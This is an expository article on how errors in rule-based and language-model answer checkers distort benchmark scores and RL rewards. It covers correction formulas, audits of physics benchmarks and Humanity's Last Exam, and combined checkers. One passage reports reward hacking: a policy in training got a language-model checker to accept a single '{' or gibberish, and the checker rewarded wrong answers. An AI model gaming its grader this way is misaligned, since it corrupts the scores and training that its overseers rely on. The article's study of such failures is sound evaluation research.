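The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. If the models had made errors at the same rates but independently, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on about 9% of the items. Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people often disagreed about the same items.

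Accurate models can still make the same errors, which limits the benefit of combining their votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so their three votes provided about as much information as 1.4 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with the 98% expected from independent checkers with the same accuracy.

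Adding weaker models to a panel made its errors more independent but did not necessarily make its verdicts more accurate. A panel of six leading models and five small open ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, but its majority verdict was right only 91.5% of the time.

Neither study used scientific answers, so the exact correlations may not apply to them. Comparing an answer with a stored reference is a narrower task than choosing the better of two responses, so shared preferences may affect the results less. But checkers that use the same reference will also repeat any errors in it.

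*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) points out that an average correlation can hide the value of a different kind of evidence when that evidence matters for only a few items. In the pyrimidine example, several language models might all accept the last string because it looks plausible, while a chemistry toolkit would count three nitrogens and reject it.

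## How much does checker error change a benchmark score?

A benchmark score depends on the model's true accuracy and on how often the checker rejects correct answers and accepts wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of science questions correctly, and the checker accepts 58% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones. The 58% matches the best of the three rule-based checkers that Huang and colleagues tried on general science. Out of 1,000 answers, the checker accepts 464 of the 800 correct ones and 2 of the 200 wrong ones, so the model scores 46.6% instead of 80%.

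Write *a* for the true accuracy, *r* for the recall, *f* for the false-positive rate and *m* for the measured score. Then

*m* = *ra* + *f*(1 − *a*) = *f* + *Ja*,

because *J* equals *r* − *f*. In the example *J* is 0.57, so a model that gets everything wrong scores 1% and a perfect model scores 58%. A real improvement of 10 points raises the score by only 5.7. Anyone who didn't know the checker's recall would probably conclude that the questions were very hard.

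The table compares this strict checker with an invented lenient one.

| True accuracy | Score with the strict checker (*r* = 58%, *f* = 1%) | Score with the lenient checker (*r* = 98%, *f* = 30%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 6.7% | 36.8% |
| 50% | 29.5% | 64.0% |
| 80% | 46.6% | 84.4% |
| 100% | 58.0% | 98.0% |

The strict checker mainly lowers the scores of good models, because they have more correct answers for it to wrongly reject, while the lenient checker mainly raises the scores of weak models. The lenient checker's two kinds of error cancel out at a true accuracy of about 94%, so the score at that point is right only by coincidence.

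### Working backwards to the true accuracy

If both error rates are known, the formula can be turned round:

*a* = (*m* − *f*) / *J*.

For the strict checker, (0.466 − 0.01)/0.57 gives back the 80%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to scores given by language models, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the same equation as above. The correction only makes sense if the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states. When *J* is 0, every model gets the same score on average, so no formula can recover the differences between models.

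To estimate *r* and *f*, people have to label some answers by hand, and the corrected score depends on what they judge. If they judge only whether an answer matches the reference, the correction estimates how often the model agrees with the reference. Suppose 15% of the references are wrong, the model is right as often on those questions as on the rest, and its answers never match a wrong reference. It then matches the reference 68% of the time, the strict checker reports 39.8%, and the corrected score is 68% instead of 80%. To get 80%, the labellers would have to judge whether each answer is true, which is much more work.

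### When the better model comes second

The formula uses a single recall for the whole test, but a checker may accept correct answers more often in one model's notation than in another's. Suppose model A gives exact expressions with units, model B gives short decimals, and the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers from each.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True accuracy | 85% | 80% |
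| Recall on the model's own answers | 70% | 90% |
| Measured score | 59.7% | 72.2% |
| Corrected with the average recall, 80% | 74.2% | 90.1% |
| Corrected with the model's own recall | 85% | 80% |

B scores more than 12 points higher than A, although A is better. B would still lead with a smaller gap in recall, for example if the checker accepted only 75% of B's correct answers.

Correcting both scores with the same error rates can't fix the order, because it subtracts the same number from each and divides by the same *J*. In this example it widens the gap. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that one set of error rates can be used for several models only if the judge errs at the same rates on all of them. That seems a strong assumption for models that tend to use different notation.

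The same paper considers another method, called PPI++, which uses labels for the particular model under test. People label a sample of that model's answers, and the estimate is

accuracy in the sample + λ × (checker's score on the full test − checker's score on the sample),

where λ is a number chosen to make the estimate as stable as possible. If people accept 78% of the sample, and the checker accepts 45% of the sample and 46.6% of the full test, the estimate with λ = 1 is 79.6%. The checker's verdicts only adjust for the sample being slightly harder or easier than the rest. The price is a fresh set of labels for every model.

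### How wide is the corrected interval?

The correction also magnifies uncertainty. With 500 questions, the uncorrected 46.6% has a 95% interval of about 42% to 51%, which doesn't include the true value even though it looks precise. Dividing by a *J* of 0.57 makes the interval almost twice as wide, and uncertainty in the error rates widens it further.

| Basis for the error rates | 95% interval for the corrected score |
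| --- | --- |
| Known exactly | 72–88% |
| 500 correct and 500 wrong answers, labelled by people | 70–90% |
| 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, labelled by people | 59–100% |

With 50 labels of each kind, the corrected score is compatible with both a mediocre model and a perfect one, since the formula gives an upper limit of 101%. A better checker would help more than extra labels. If recall were 95% and the false-positive rate stayed the same, 50 labels of each kind would give an interval of about 73% to 87%.

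Nearly all of the interval's extra width comes from uncertainty about the recall, because most of this model's answers are correct. For a model that is mostly wrong, the false-positive rate would matter more. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* therefore proposes dividing the labelling effort between correct and wrong answers so that the interval is as short as possible.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to peer-review comments rather than scientific answers. An automatic judge decided whether pairs of comments were similar. It correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, which gives a *J* of 0.84. To get an interval, the researchers redrew the reviewed papers and both error rates at random 10,000 times and applied the correction each time. They still had to assume that the judge's error rates were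 the same across all 65,704 pairs.

The correction can give impossible results when there are too few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one error rate for a set of film recommendations was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected values came out above 100%. The paper corrected the judges' own accuracies instead of the share of answers they accepted, so too few labels may not be the reason. For a judge that is right 90% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers, this correction gives (0.9 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.9 − 1), or exactly 100%, so values around 100% are expected.

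### Six physics benchmarks, graded again

The physics audit from earlier sections, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, gives an idea of how much checker error changes scores. A team mostly from Yale University tested GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on six benchmarks and had physicists work out why answers failed. PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics draw on existing exercises and exams. Experts wrote the questions for HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam), CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) and CritPt (research-level physics).

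The table shows GPT-5.6-Sol's average score per attempt before and after the audit.

| Benchmark | Original checker | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PHYBench | Rule-based | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | Rule-based | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | Rules, then a language model | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
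| HLE-Physics | Language model | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | Language model | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | Run by Artificial Analysis | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

All the later scores come from the same language-model checker, which the auditors adapted from Humanity's Last Exam. They also used it for CMT-Benchmark before the audit, because that benchmark has no public checker.

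On four of the benchmarks, the auditors collected the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed in a separate run and attributed each failure to the reference answer, the checker or the model. The last column of the next table uses their counts to estimate the share of GPT-5.6-Sol's correct answers that the original checker accepted. The estimate assumes that every accepted answer was correct and that its question was sound.

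| Benchmark | Failed questions | Reference errors | Checker errors | Model errors | Estimated recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 | 52% |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 | 35% |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 96% |
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 | 96% |

On the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the model was at fault in 4 of 152 cases. The other 148 were 91 checker errors and 57 reference errors.

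The two rule-based checkers account for nearly all the checker errors. The rope-tension answer that scored zero is one of the 40 on PHYBench. The estimated recalls of 52% and 35% are about as low as those Huang and colleagues found on general science questions, so the strict checker at the start of this section isn't an extreme case. PHYBench's own headline score would be less harsh because it gives partial credit, whereas the auditors counted only answers with full marks as correct.

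Where a language model took part in the checking, most of the failures were reference errors. Some of these are obvious on inspection. One question in HLE-Physics asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ, neither of which can be negative, but the reference answer is −√2. The correct answer is 2 − √2, and the reference has an arithmetic slip in its last line. A question in PRISM-Physics asks how long an electron was in flight without giving a distance or a speed, yet the reference answer is 33 nanoseconds. No checker could have marked these questions properly, however well it handled notation.

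The counts may somewhat understate both model errors and checker errors. If a question was flawed, the auditors recorded only a reference error, even if the model had also made a mistake or the checker had also misread the answer.

### Three models change places

On PHYBench, the audit reversed the order of the models much as in the invented example.

| Model | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- |
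| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 89.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39.5% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 26.5% | 90.2% |

GPT-5.6-Sol went from last to first, but its new lead means little because it got only one more answer right than Gemini out of 348 (87 remaining questions with four attempts each). The more interesting result is that a 20-point gap between the two disappeared. That gap probably had more to do with how each model writes its formulas than with physics, though the audit doesn't break the checker's errors down by model.

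### What did the audit leave out?

A question from HLE-Physics or PHYBench went to the reviewers only if GPT-5.6-Sol failed it up to five times in a row, while one failure was enough on PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics. Nobody reviewed the accepted answers on any of the four benchmarks, and some of those answers may have been wrong, so the audit's counts can't provide a value for *J*.

The selection also raises the scores arithmetically. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 questions, and reviewers find that 18 of the 40 it failed are flawed. Dropping those 18 raises the score to 60 out of 82, or 73%, without any change to the answers or the checker. It is reasonable to drop a question that has no right answer, but some of the 60 questions the model passed may be flawed too, because it happened to choose the intended convention or reproduced the mistake in the reference. If 12 of them were flawed,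 dropping all 30 flawed questions would leave 48 out of 70, or 69%.

Removing questions could account for the whole rise in GPT-5.6-Sol's HLE-Physics score, from 47.3% to 78.7%. The original score amounts to about 95.5 of 202 questions. If the model had earned all of that credit on the 116 questions that remained, dropping the others would by itself have raised its score to 82.3%. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, the same calculation gives at most 30.5% and 17.6%, far below the corrected scores of 90.2% and 94.6%, so nearly all of the rise on those two must come from the new checker and the new runs.

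The auditors reply that the model often solved a question correctly when the reference was wrong, so the dropped questions are not simply the ones it couldn't do. CMT-Benchmark supports this. Experts reviewed all 50 of its questions, including those the model had passed, and found 30 flawed. They repaired 29 and dropped one, and the score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same checker. This is the audit's cleanest estimate of how much reference errors lower the score. However, some repairs add an assumption to the question, which could make it easier, although the auditors say they did not simplify the physics.

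The selection may also favour GPT-5.6-Sol over the other models. Reviewers saw only questions that it had failed, so a flawed question that it passed and Fable 5 failed stayed in the benchmark. The two were nearly level on HLE-Physics before the audit, at 47.3% and 47.0%, but GPT-5.6-Sol was 3 points ahead afterwards. Its one-answer lead on PHYBench may also reflect this selection.

The reviewers for these four benchmarks were physics PhD students, who saw an AI system's preliminary review before giving their own verdicts. Two of them labelled 196 of the 250 failures and agreed on 71%. A third review settled the disagreements. Most were about whether the reference or the checker was wrong, which doesn't affect the verdict on the model. Only 22 involved a possible model error. Even if all 22 had been judged model errors, the model would have been at fault in at most 34 of the 250 cases, or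 14%. So the main finding doesn't depend on how the disagreements were settled, but the split between checker errors and reference errors is less certain than the exact counts suggest.

### Why did CritPt go from 32% to 83%?

The largest gap on an expert-written benchmark is also the hardest to interpret, because more than the checker changed between the two scores. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported 32.3% for GPT-5.6-Sol on CritPt's 70 problems. The auditors got 82.6% on 56 of those problems before repairing any of them. They conclude that most of the gap comes from differences in evaluation, not from flaws in the questions, and compare it with the checker errors on PHYBench.

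| | Reported score | Auditors' score before repairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-Sol's score | 32.3% | 82.6% |
| Problems | All 70 | The 56 for which the auditors found experts |
| Reference answers | The official ones, which are not public | The auditors' own solutions |
| Attempts averaged | 5 | 4 |
| Prompt and tools | Those of Artificial Analysis | Prompt from Humanity's Last Exam, tools switched on |
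| Verdicts | Published only as a total | Available for each problem |

The choice of problems can explain only a small part of the gap. A score of 32.3% on 70 problems is equivalent to solving 22.6 problems. If all of those were among the 56, the score on the 56 would be 40.4%, which leaves 42 points of the gap unexplained. If GPT-5.6-Sol failed all 14 of the missing problems, its score on the full set under the auditors' procedure would still be 66%.

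Averaging over four attempts instead of five shouldn't change the expected score. Tools may matter more, but they are unlikely to be the main cause of the increase. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no tools in the auditors' runs, and its score still rose from a reported 17.7% to 54.6% on the repaired set.

That leaves the checker, the prompt and the reference answers, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed. If the official references contain many mistakes, those mistakes explain the low score, and a better checker would not have helped. If the official references are sound, either the original checker must have rejected many good answers or the auditors' references contain errors that favor the model. The last possibility deserves some weight because only one expert solved each problem and could use AI tools. A reference derived with a language model's help may share that model's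 mistakes, which would let a wrong answer pass.

The repairs made less difference. The experts found flaws in 21 of the 56 problems, repaired 19 and dropped two, and the score rose from 82.6% to 87.5%. The answer to one flawed problem was an energy, but the problem didn't specify whether the model's interactions used Pauli matrices or spin operators. Both conventions are common, and they give energies that differ by a factor of four.

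A separate review of the same benchmark, covered in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, gives some support to the higher figure. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* reports that Anthropic obtained expert corrections to 31 problem statements, and that Fable 5.1 averaged 88.4% over 16 attempts on the corrected version. The model, the corrected problems and the judge all differ from the Yale team's, so the closeness of 88.4% to 87.5% is partly luck. Anthropic was also testing its own model. But both groups found that a large share of the problem statements needed correcting, and in both cases a leading model then solved most of the problems. The 32% figure would be hard to defend as an estimate of what these models can do on well-posed versions of the questions.

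### When the model was right and the experts were wrong

One way to avoid errors in comparing formulas is to ask for numbers instead. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from theoretical physicists, each of which would take a leading specialist about a day or less. Many of the answers were formulas. Chandra and colleagues thought that using a language model to compare these with the reference answers would add another source of error, so they added numerical values to the questions. For example, a question about how fast axions (hypothetical particles) turn into photons in a solid now includes the coupling strength, the refractive index and two axion masses, and the answer is the two resulting rates.

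GPT-6 Astra, with access to web search and programming tools, got 49 of the 50 problems right. At first it seemed to have made several more mistakes, but when Chandra and colleagues went back to the physicists who had supplied the problems, the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions. Each time, the model's answer agreed with the corrected solution. The paper doesn't give the number of these errors, but each one, left uncorrected, would have lowered the model's score by 2 percentage points.

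As in the Yale audit, disagreements between the model's answer and the reference prompted the recheck, so a wrong reference that the model reproduced would have gone unnoticed. A model is unlikely to reproduce a wrong number that can't be guessed unless its answer and the reference share a source. Some contributors used AI tools when solving their problems, so a shared source can't be ruled out.

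Asking for numerical answers did not remove all ambiguity either. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues found that two problems did not specify a convention, and they changed the answer key to accept the conventions that the tested models had used. A future model that picks another valid convention would be marked wrong. They also warn that one problem, which asks for an equation that produces a given curve, can't easily be changed to have a numerical answer. This is the one problem that GPT-6 Astra failed, and no other model solved it.

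Chandra and colleagues remark that models scored higher on their benchmark than on some others, including CritPt, although their own problems look more advanced. They say inaccurate evaluation on the other benchmarks may be one reason. The models they tested were also newer than those in the Yale audit, which must explain some of the difference.

### How many answers in Humanity's Last Exam are wrong?

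Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, and its makers chose them in a way that tends to collect errors in the reference answers. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how they tried each submission on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. About 13,000 submissions went on to human review. This filter removes sound questions that the models can answer, but it keeps almost every question with a wrong reference answer, because a model's correct answer doesn't match the reference.

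Suppose a benchmark drops the questions for which models' answers match the reference answer. Suppose also that 5% of submitted questions have a wrong reference answer, and that the models can answer 80% of the sound ones. Out of 100 submissions, all 5 faulty questions survive, along with 19 of the 95 sound ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. Human reviewers then have to find the faulty questions, but *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) says reviewers didn't have to check the full accuracy of a solution if that would take more than five minutes. Checking a graduate-level derivation usually takes longer.

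In July 2025, FutureHouse, the research organisation that built ether0, reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It ran a literature-search agent called Crow on the 321 questions and also consulted independent experts (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*). Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the reference answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks. A paper that contradicts an answer can itself be wrong. FutureHouse also builds literature agents, so it had an interest in showing that they work.

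Phan and colleagues, who made the exam, did their own check and added the results to a revised version of their paper. They report that experts disagreed with the reference answer on 15.4% of questions, and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. If one expert's objection is enough to count a question as faulty, the 18% rises to 25%, which is close to FutureHouse's figure. Much of the dispute was therefore about how many experts have to object before a question counts as faulty. Phan and colleagues also introduced HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam meant to change as people find faults.

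The effect of the definition is even clearer in physics. The Yale audit attributed 86 failures among 202 questions to the question or the reference answer, so at least 43% of the questions were flawed by its standards. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* found an incorrect or unphysical reference answer in 16 of 99 physics questions. Only the Yale figure includes ambiguous questions and missing assumptions.

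In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) reviewed the whole exam. They confirmed 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. The last two groups make up about three quarters of the exam, but they can't all be counted as errors, because some revisions only affect the worked solution, which isn't used in scoring, and "uncertain" often means that nobody on the team could settle the matter. The reviewers also had several language models attempt each question and looked at where the models' answers differed from the reference answers. This may have pulled some corrections towards the models' answers, although experts made the final decisions.

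The corrections raised the scores of the seven models in the results table by about 8 to 12 points. On the questions with a revised statement or answer, scores rose by 30 to 40 points. Claude Opus 4.6 led on these questions before the revisions with 20.0%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 led afterwards with 52.5%. On the full set of text-only questions, however, no model overtook another. Faulty references seem to have lowered every model's score by a similar amount, whereas PHYBench's checker lowered GPT-5.6-Sol's score far more than Gemini's.

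The choice of checker seems to matter less for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Scale AI, one of the exam's two makers, notes that a different judge model or prompt could produce slightly different scores, for example by requiring more or less precision. In the Yale audit, only 4 of the 98 failures on HLE-Physics were checker errors.

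## What makes a checker more reliable, and at what cost?

On Humanity's Last Exam, flawed questions and reference answers lowered scores much more than the checker did. Anyone who wants more reliable verdicts should therefore examine the questions before replacing the checker.

### Asking for an answer that software can check

A question can prevent many disputes by stating the notation, unit, precision and conventions of the answer.

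| Loose wording | Checkable wording | Error it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is the product? | Give the main organic product as one SMILES string. Mark stereochemistry and leave out solvents and salts. | Rejecting a name or an added salt |
| How much energy does the reaction release? | Give the energy released in kJ/mol, to three significant figures. | Rejecting a right answer in kcal/mol |
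| What is the force between the ends? | Give the force between the ends, counting repulsion as positive. | Rejecting the right force with the opposite sign |

Every question of the same type should carry the same instructions. If only some questions ask for stereochemistry, the request is a hint.

Repairing the flawed questions in CMT-Benchmark raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score by about 26 points, which is the best measurement of the benefit. Some of those repairs corrected reference answers, so clearer wording explains only part of the rise. The repairs required experts to review every question.

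Instructions about answer format can also be wrong. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, added a line to each question describing the Python object that the checker required. One of these lines showed `Matrix` instead of the required `sympy.Matrix`, and the checker rejected a valid answer.

Dropping questions whose answers are hard to check may narrow what a model learns. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained each of two models once on 5,000 mathematics questions with easily checked answers and once on 5,000 whose correct answers a rule-based checker often rejects. They used that same checker in both cases. On a test of hard-to-check answers, the models scored 5.6 and 6.8 points lower when trained on the easily checked questions. Half of the test came from the same collection as the hard-to-check training questions,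 which probably explains some of the gap.

### What should the software decide?

Domain software is fast and gives the same verdict every time. In Zouak and colleagues' project, a short Python program checks each answer, typically in 0.13 seconds. Writing a separate program for each question takes the most work. The team had a language model write them, and only 4,707 of 18,262 candidate questions ended up with a program that passed the team's filters. The filtering matters because, in a study of software tests that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the repairs written by a language model were defective.

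RDKit already provides most of what a checker needs to compare molecules, but the builder still has to decide what happens when a conversion fails. *VERDICT* (2026), a system that reads molecular structures from images in documents, compares the readings of several programs by their InChIKeys, which are short codes computed from InChIs. It discards any reading for which it can't generate an InChIKey. When its developers let it fall back on canonical SMILES instead, the number of accepted structures rose from 6,881 to 9,074, but none of the 2,193 additional structures was a complete molecule. They were all fragments or contained placeholder atoms.

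*VERDICT* also rejects any structure with fewer than six non-hydrogen atoms. That rule may suit its images, but an answer checker that used it would reject ethanol, which has three.

If RDKit can't parse an answer, the checker should pass it on instead of rejecting it, since it may be a correct name.

### A second opinion on rejected answers

A combined checker runs the rules first and sends only the rejected answers to a language model. An answer passes if either accepts it. Suppose the rules have a recall *r* and a false-positive rate *f*, and the language model accepts a share *r*₂ of the correct answers it sees and *f*₂ of the wrong ones. The combined checker then has

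recall = *r* + (1 − *r*)*r*₂ and false-positive rate = *f* + (1 − *f*)*f*₂.

The strict checker from the previous section has a recall of 58% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If the language model reviews the answers that this checker rejects, and accepts 80% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones, recall rises to 92% and the false-positive rate to 6%. Neither rate can fall, because the language model can overturn only rejections.

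Huang and colleagues measured the precision and recall of *Math Verify* with and without several language models. The table shows their figures as numbers of answers per 1,000 correct answers in the data.

| Language model added | Dataset | Correct answers recovered | Extra wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR | 33 | about 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Skywork-OR1 | 26 | about 33 |
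| xVerify-3B | DeepScaleR | 42 | about 3 |
| xVerify-3B | Skywork-OR1 | 81 | about 0 |

On Skywork-OR1, the harder dataset, the wrong answers the general model accepted outnumbered the correct ones it recovered. The classifier xVerify did much better. Each dataset has only 2,000 answers, and these figures cover only those written by one of the four models, so the small counts are uncertain.

### How much does the second opinion help training?

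Xu and colleagues collected 226,000 mathematics answers that a rule-based checker called Prime Verifier had rejected. Two language models judged each answer, and they agreed that 38.5% were correct. The researchers reviewed 200 of those by hand and agreed with the models on 199. The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, not a false-negative rate. It may be slightly too low, because a correct answer counted only if both models accepted it.

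They used these judgments to train TinyV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that reviews Prime Verifier's rejections and replies only "True" or "False". Using TinyV during training raised one model's average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5%, and another's from 57.2% to 60.0%. Each training step took about 6% longer.

Most of these 2.6- and 2.8-point gains come from the benchmark that Xu and colleagues built from hard-to-check answers, where scores rose by 10.0 and 6.4 points. On the other three benchmarks, the average gains were 0.2 and 1.6 points. Prime Verifier graded those three and may have rejected correct answers in formats that TinyV had rewarded, which would understate the gains. But the training questions were ones where Prime Verifier had rejected correct answers, so the benefit on ordinary questions is probably smaller.

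Huang and colleagues trained a model on DeepScaleR using a checker that combined *Math Verify* with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The trained model averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when the checker used only *Math Verify*'s rules. Training took 25.7% longer, which is not surprising, since the checking model writes out its reasoning before each verdict.

They also trained a model on general science questions and tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The model scored 36.4% before training, 41.4% after training with the rules, and 45.0% after training with a combined checker. The difference between the last two scores is seven questions, which could be chance.

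### When the second opinion makes things worse

A third science run used a combined checker that included a language model Huang and colleagues had trained to check answers. The policy ended at 35.9%, slightly below where it started. After about 200 steps, the checker's rewards had risen well above those GPT-4o would have given, so the checker was rewarding wrong answers.

In the mathematics runs, the policy got this checker to accept a single symbol, such as `{`, or long stretches of gibberish. The rules correctly rejected the bracket, but that rejection sent it to the language model, which accepted it.

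An ordinary accuracy test would not have predicted this. On answers that *Math Verify* had not accepted, the extra training raised the language model's average precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. A test with six types of deliberately meaningless or misleading answers was more informative. The specially trained model accepted between 11% and 35% of each type, while xVerify-3B accepted at most 1.1% of any type. When Huang and colleagues used xVerify-3B in a training run, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. They recommend classifiers over models that write out their reasoning, though the training result comes from one run.

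Retraining a checker on answers that have fooled it also helps. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which this cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42. Newly discovered tricks still fooled the retrained checkers 9–31% of the time.

A checker for molecules could use the language model only to translate a name into SMILES, without showing it the reference answer, and then use RDKit to compare the result with the reference. A bad translation would rarely match the reference by accident, so most of the remaining errors would be false negatives. Nobody seems to have measured how well this works as a training reward.

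### Correcting the training instead of the verdicts

Another approach leaves most wrong rejections uncorrected and adjusts for them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues send a random 10% of rejected answers to TinyV and use the results to estimate the false-negative rate.

Suppose the rules accept 400 of 1,000 answers and reject 600. TinyV reviews 60 of the rejected answers and overturns 10 rejections, which suggests about 100 false negatives among the 600. The estimated false-negative rate ρ is 100/(400 + 100), or 20%. This assumes that TinyV's verdicts are correct and that the rules never accept a wrong answer.

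The method gives each accepted answer a weight of ρ and each rejected answer a weight of ρ − 1, which here are 0.2 and −0.8. A positive weight makes an answer more likely in future and a negative weight makes it less likely. The rules accept a correct answer 80% of the time, so its average weight is

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0,

while a wrong answer gets −0.8. On average, training leaves correct answers alone and suppresses wrong ones. Since the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, the correct ones become more likely.

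The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Rules only | Language model only | Rules and sampled appeals | Appeals and correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

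The correction beat the rules alone by 1.4 to 2.4 points. It also took little extra computation, with only 8,255 calls to TinyV in the first model's training run. But the advantage disappeared for two of the four models when each had eight attempts at a question.

The appeals without the correction did worse than the rules alone for three of the four models, which seems to contradict Xu and colleagues' result with the same TinyV. However, Xu and colleagues sent every rejected answer to TinyV rather than a 10% sample, which can give two identical correct answers different rewards. They also chose training questions for their false negatives, so there were more correct answers to recover.

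The reason the correction works is not obvious. The weights 0.2 and −0.8 are the usual rewards of 1 and 0 with 0.8 subtracted from each, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting a constant doesn't change the average update in the idealised theory. The gain may come from how the algorithm handles small batches. Ordinarily it learns nothing from a question if the rules reject every answer, but with the correction it makes all of those answers less likely.

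### When one error rate is not enough

The method assumes that the rules reject every correct answer with the same probability. This is unlikely to hold for science questions, since a checker may read numbers well and formulas badly. Suppose half of the correct answers are numbers, of which the rules reject 5%, and half are formulas, of which they reject 45%. The estimated rejection rate is then 25%, so accepted answers get a weight of 0.25 and rejected answers get −0.75. On average, a correct number gets a weight of +0.2 and a correct formula gets −0.2.

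Training would therefore discourage correct formulas, though less than wrong answers, which get −0.75. A model that could answer either way would learn to give numbers instead. Cai and colleagues tested a similar case by adding artificial errors that depended on the answer's format. Training without the correction lowered the average score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with it raised the score to 31.9%. So the method can work even when the error rate varies somewhat.

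The correction can't repair a wrong reference answer. On such a question, the rules reject every correct answer and accept the stored wrong answer, so the weights favour the mistake. Gupta and Joshi report that the correction failed in a study where the stored answers were the model's own typical mistakes, even when it was given the true error rates. Checking the references again did work.

### How should experts test a checker?

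Rewriting correct answers in equivalent forms can expose a checker's false negatives with little effort, but it doesn't show how the checker handles a model's real answers. To find that out, experts have to judge a sample of those answers. The sample should come from the model being tested and include both answers the checker accepted and answers it rejected. At least two experts should judge each answer without seeing the checker's verdict.

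The audit by Zouak and colleagues meets some of these conditions. Their models look for counterexamples to false mathematical statements. The researchers made each statement by removing one assumption from a theorem. According to one theorem, √*a* + √*b* satisfies no polynomial equation of degree below four if *a*, *b* and *ab* are not squares. Without the assumption about *a*, a model can answer *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, because 1 + √2 solves the quadratic *x*² − 2*x* − 1 = 0. The checker tests whether the remaining assumptions hold and the conclusion fails.

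One of the researchers reviewed 177 of these verdicts.

| Checker's verdict | Reviewed | Confirmed | Wrong | 95% interval for the share that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted | 101 | 99 | 2 | 0.5–6.9% |
| Rejected | 76 | 74 | 2 | 0.7–9.1% |
| All | 177 | 173 | 4 | 0.9–5.7% |

The checker was right in 97.7% of the sampled cases, but its true error rate could plausibly be more than twice the observed 2.3%. The intervals also depend on the reviewer's judgments being correct, which no second reviewer checked.

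One of the four errors came from the `Matrix` instruction. In another, the statement was still true without the removed assumption, and the checker rejected the model's correct reply that no counterexample exists. In the other two, the checker accepted invalid counterexamples, including one that satisfied the assumptions but didn't contradict the conclusion. Zouak and colleagues say that no error came from a faulty checking program, which is hard to reconcile with the checker accepting that counterexample.

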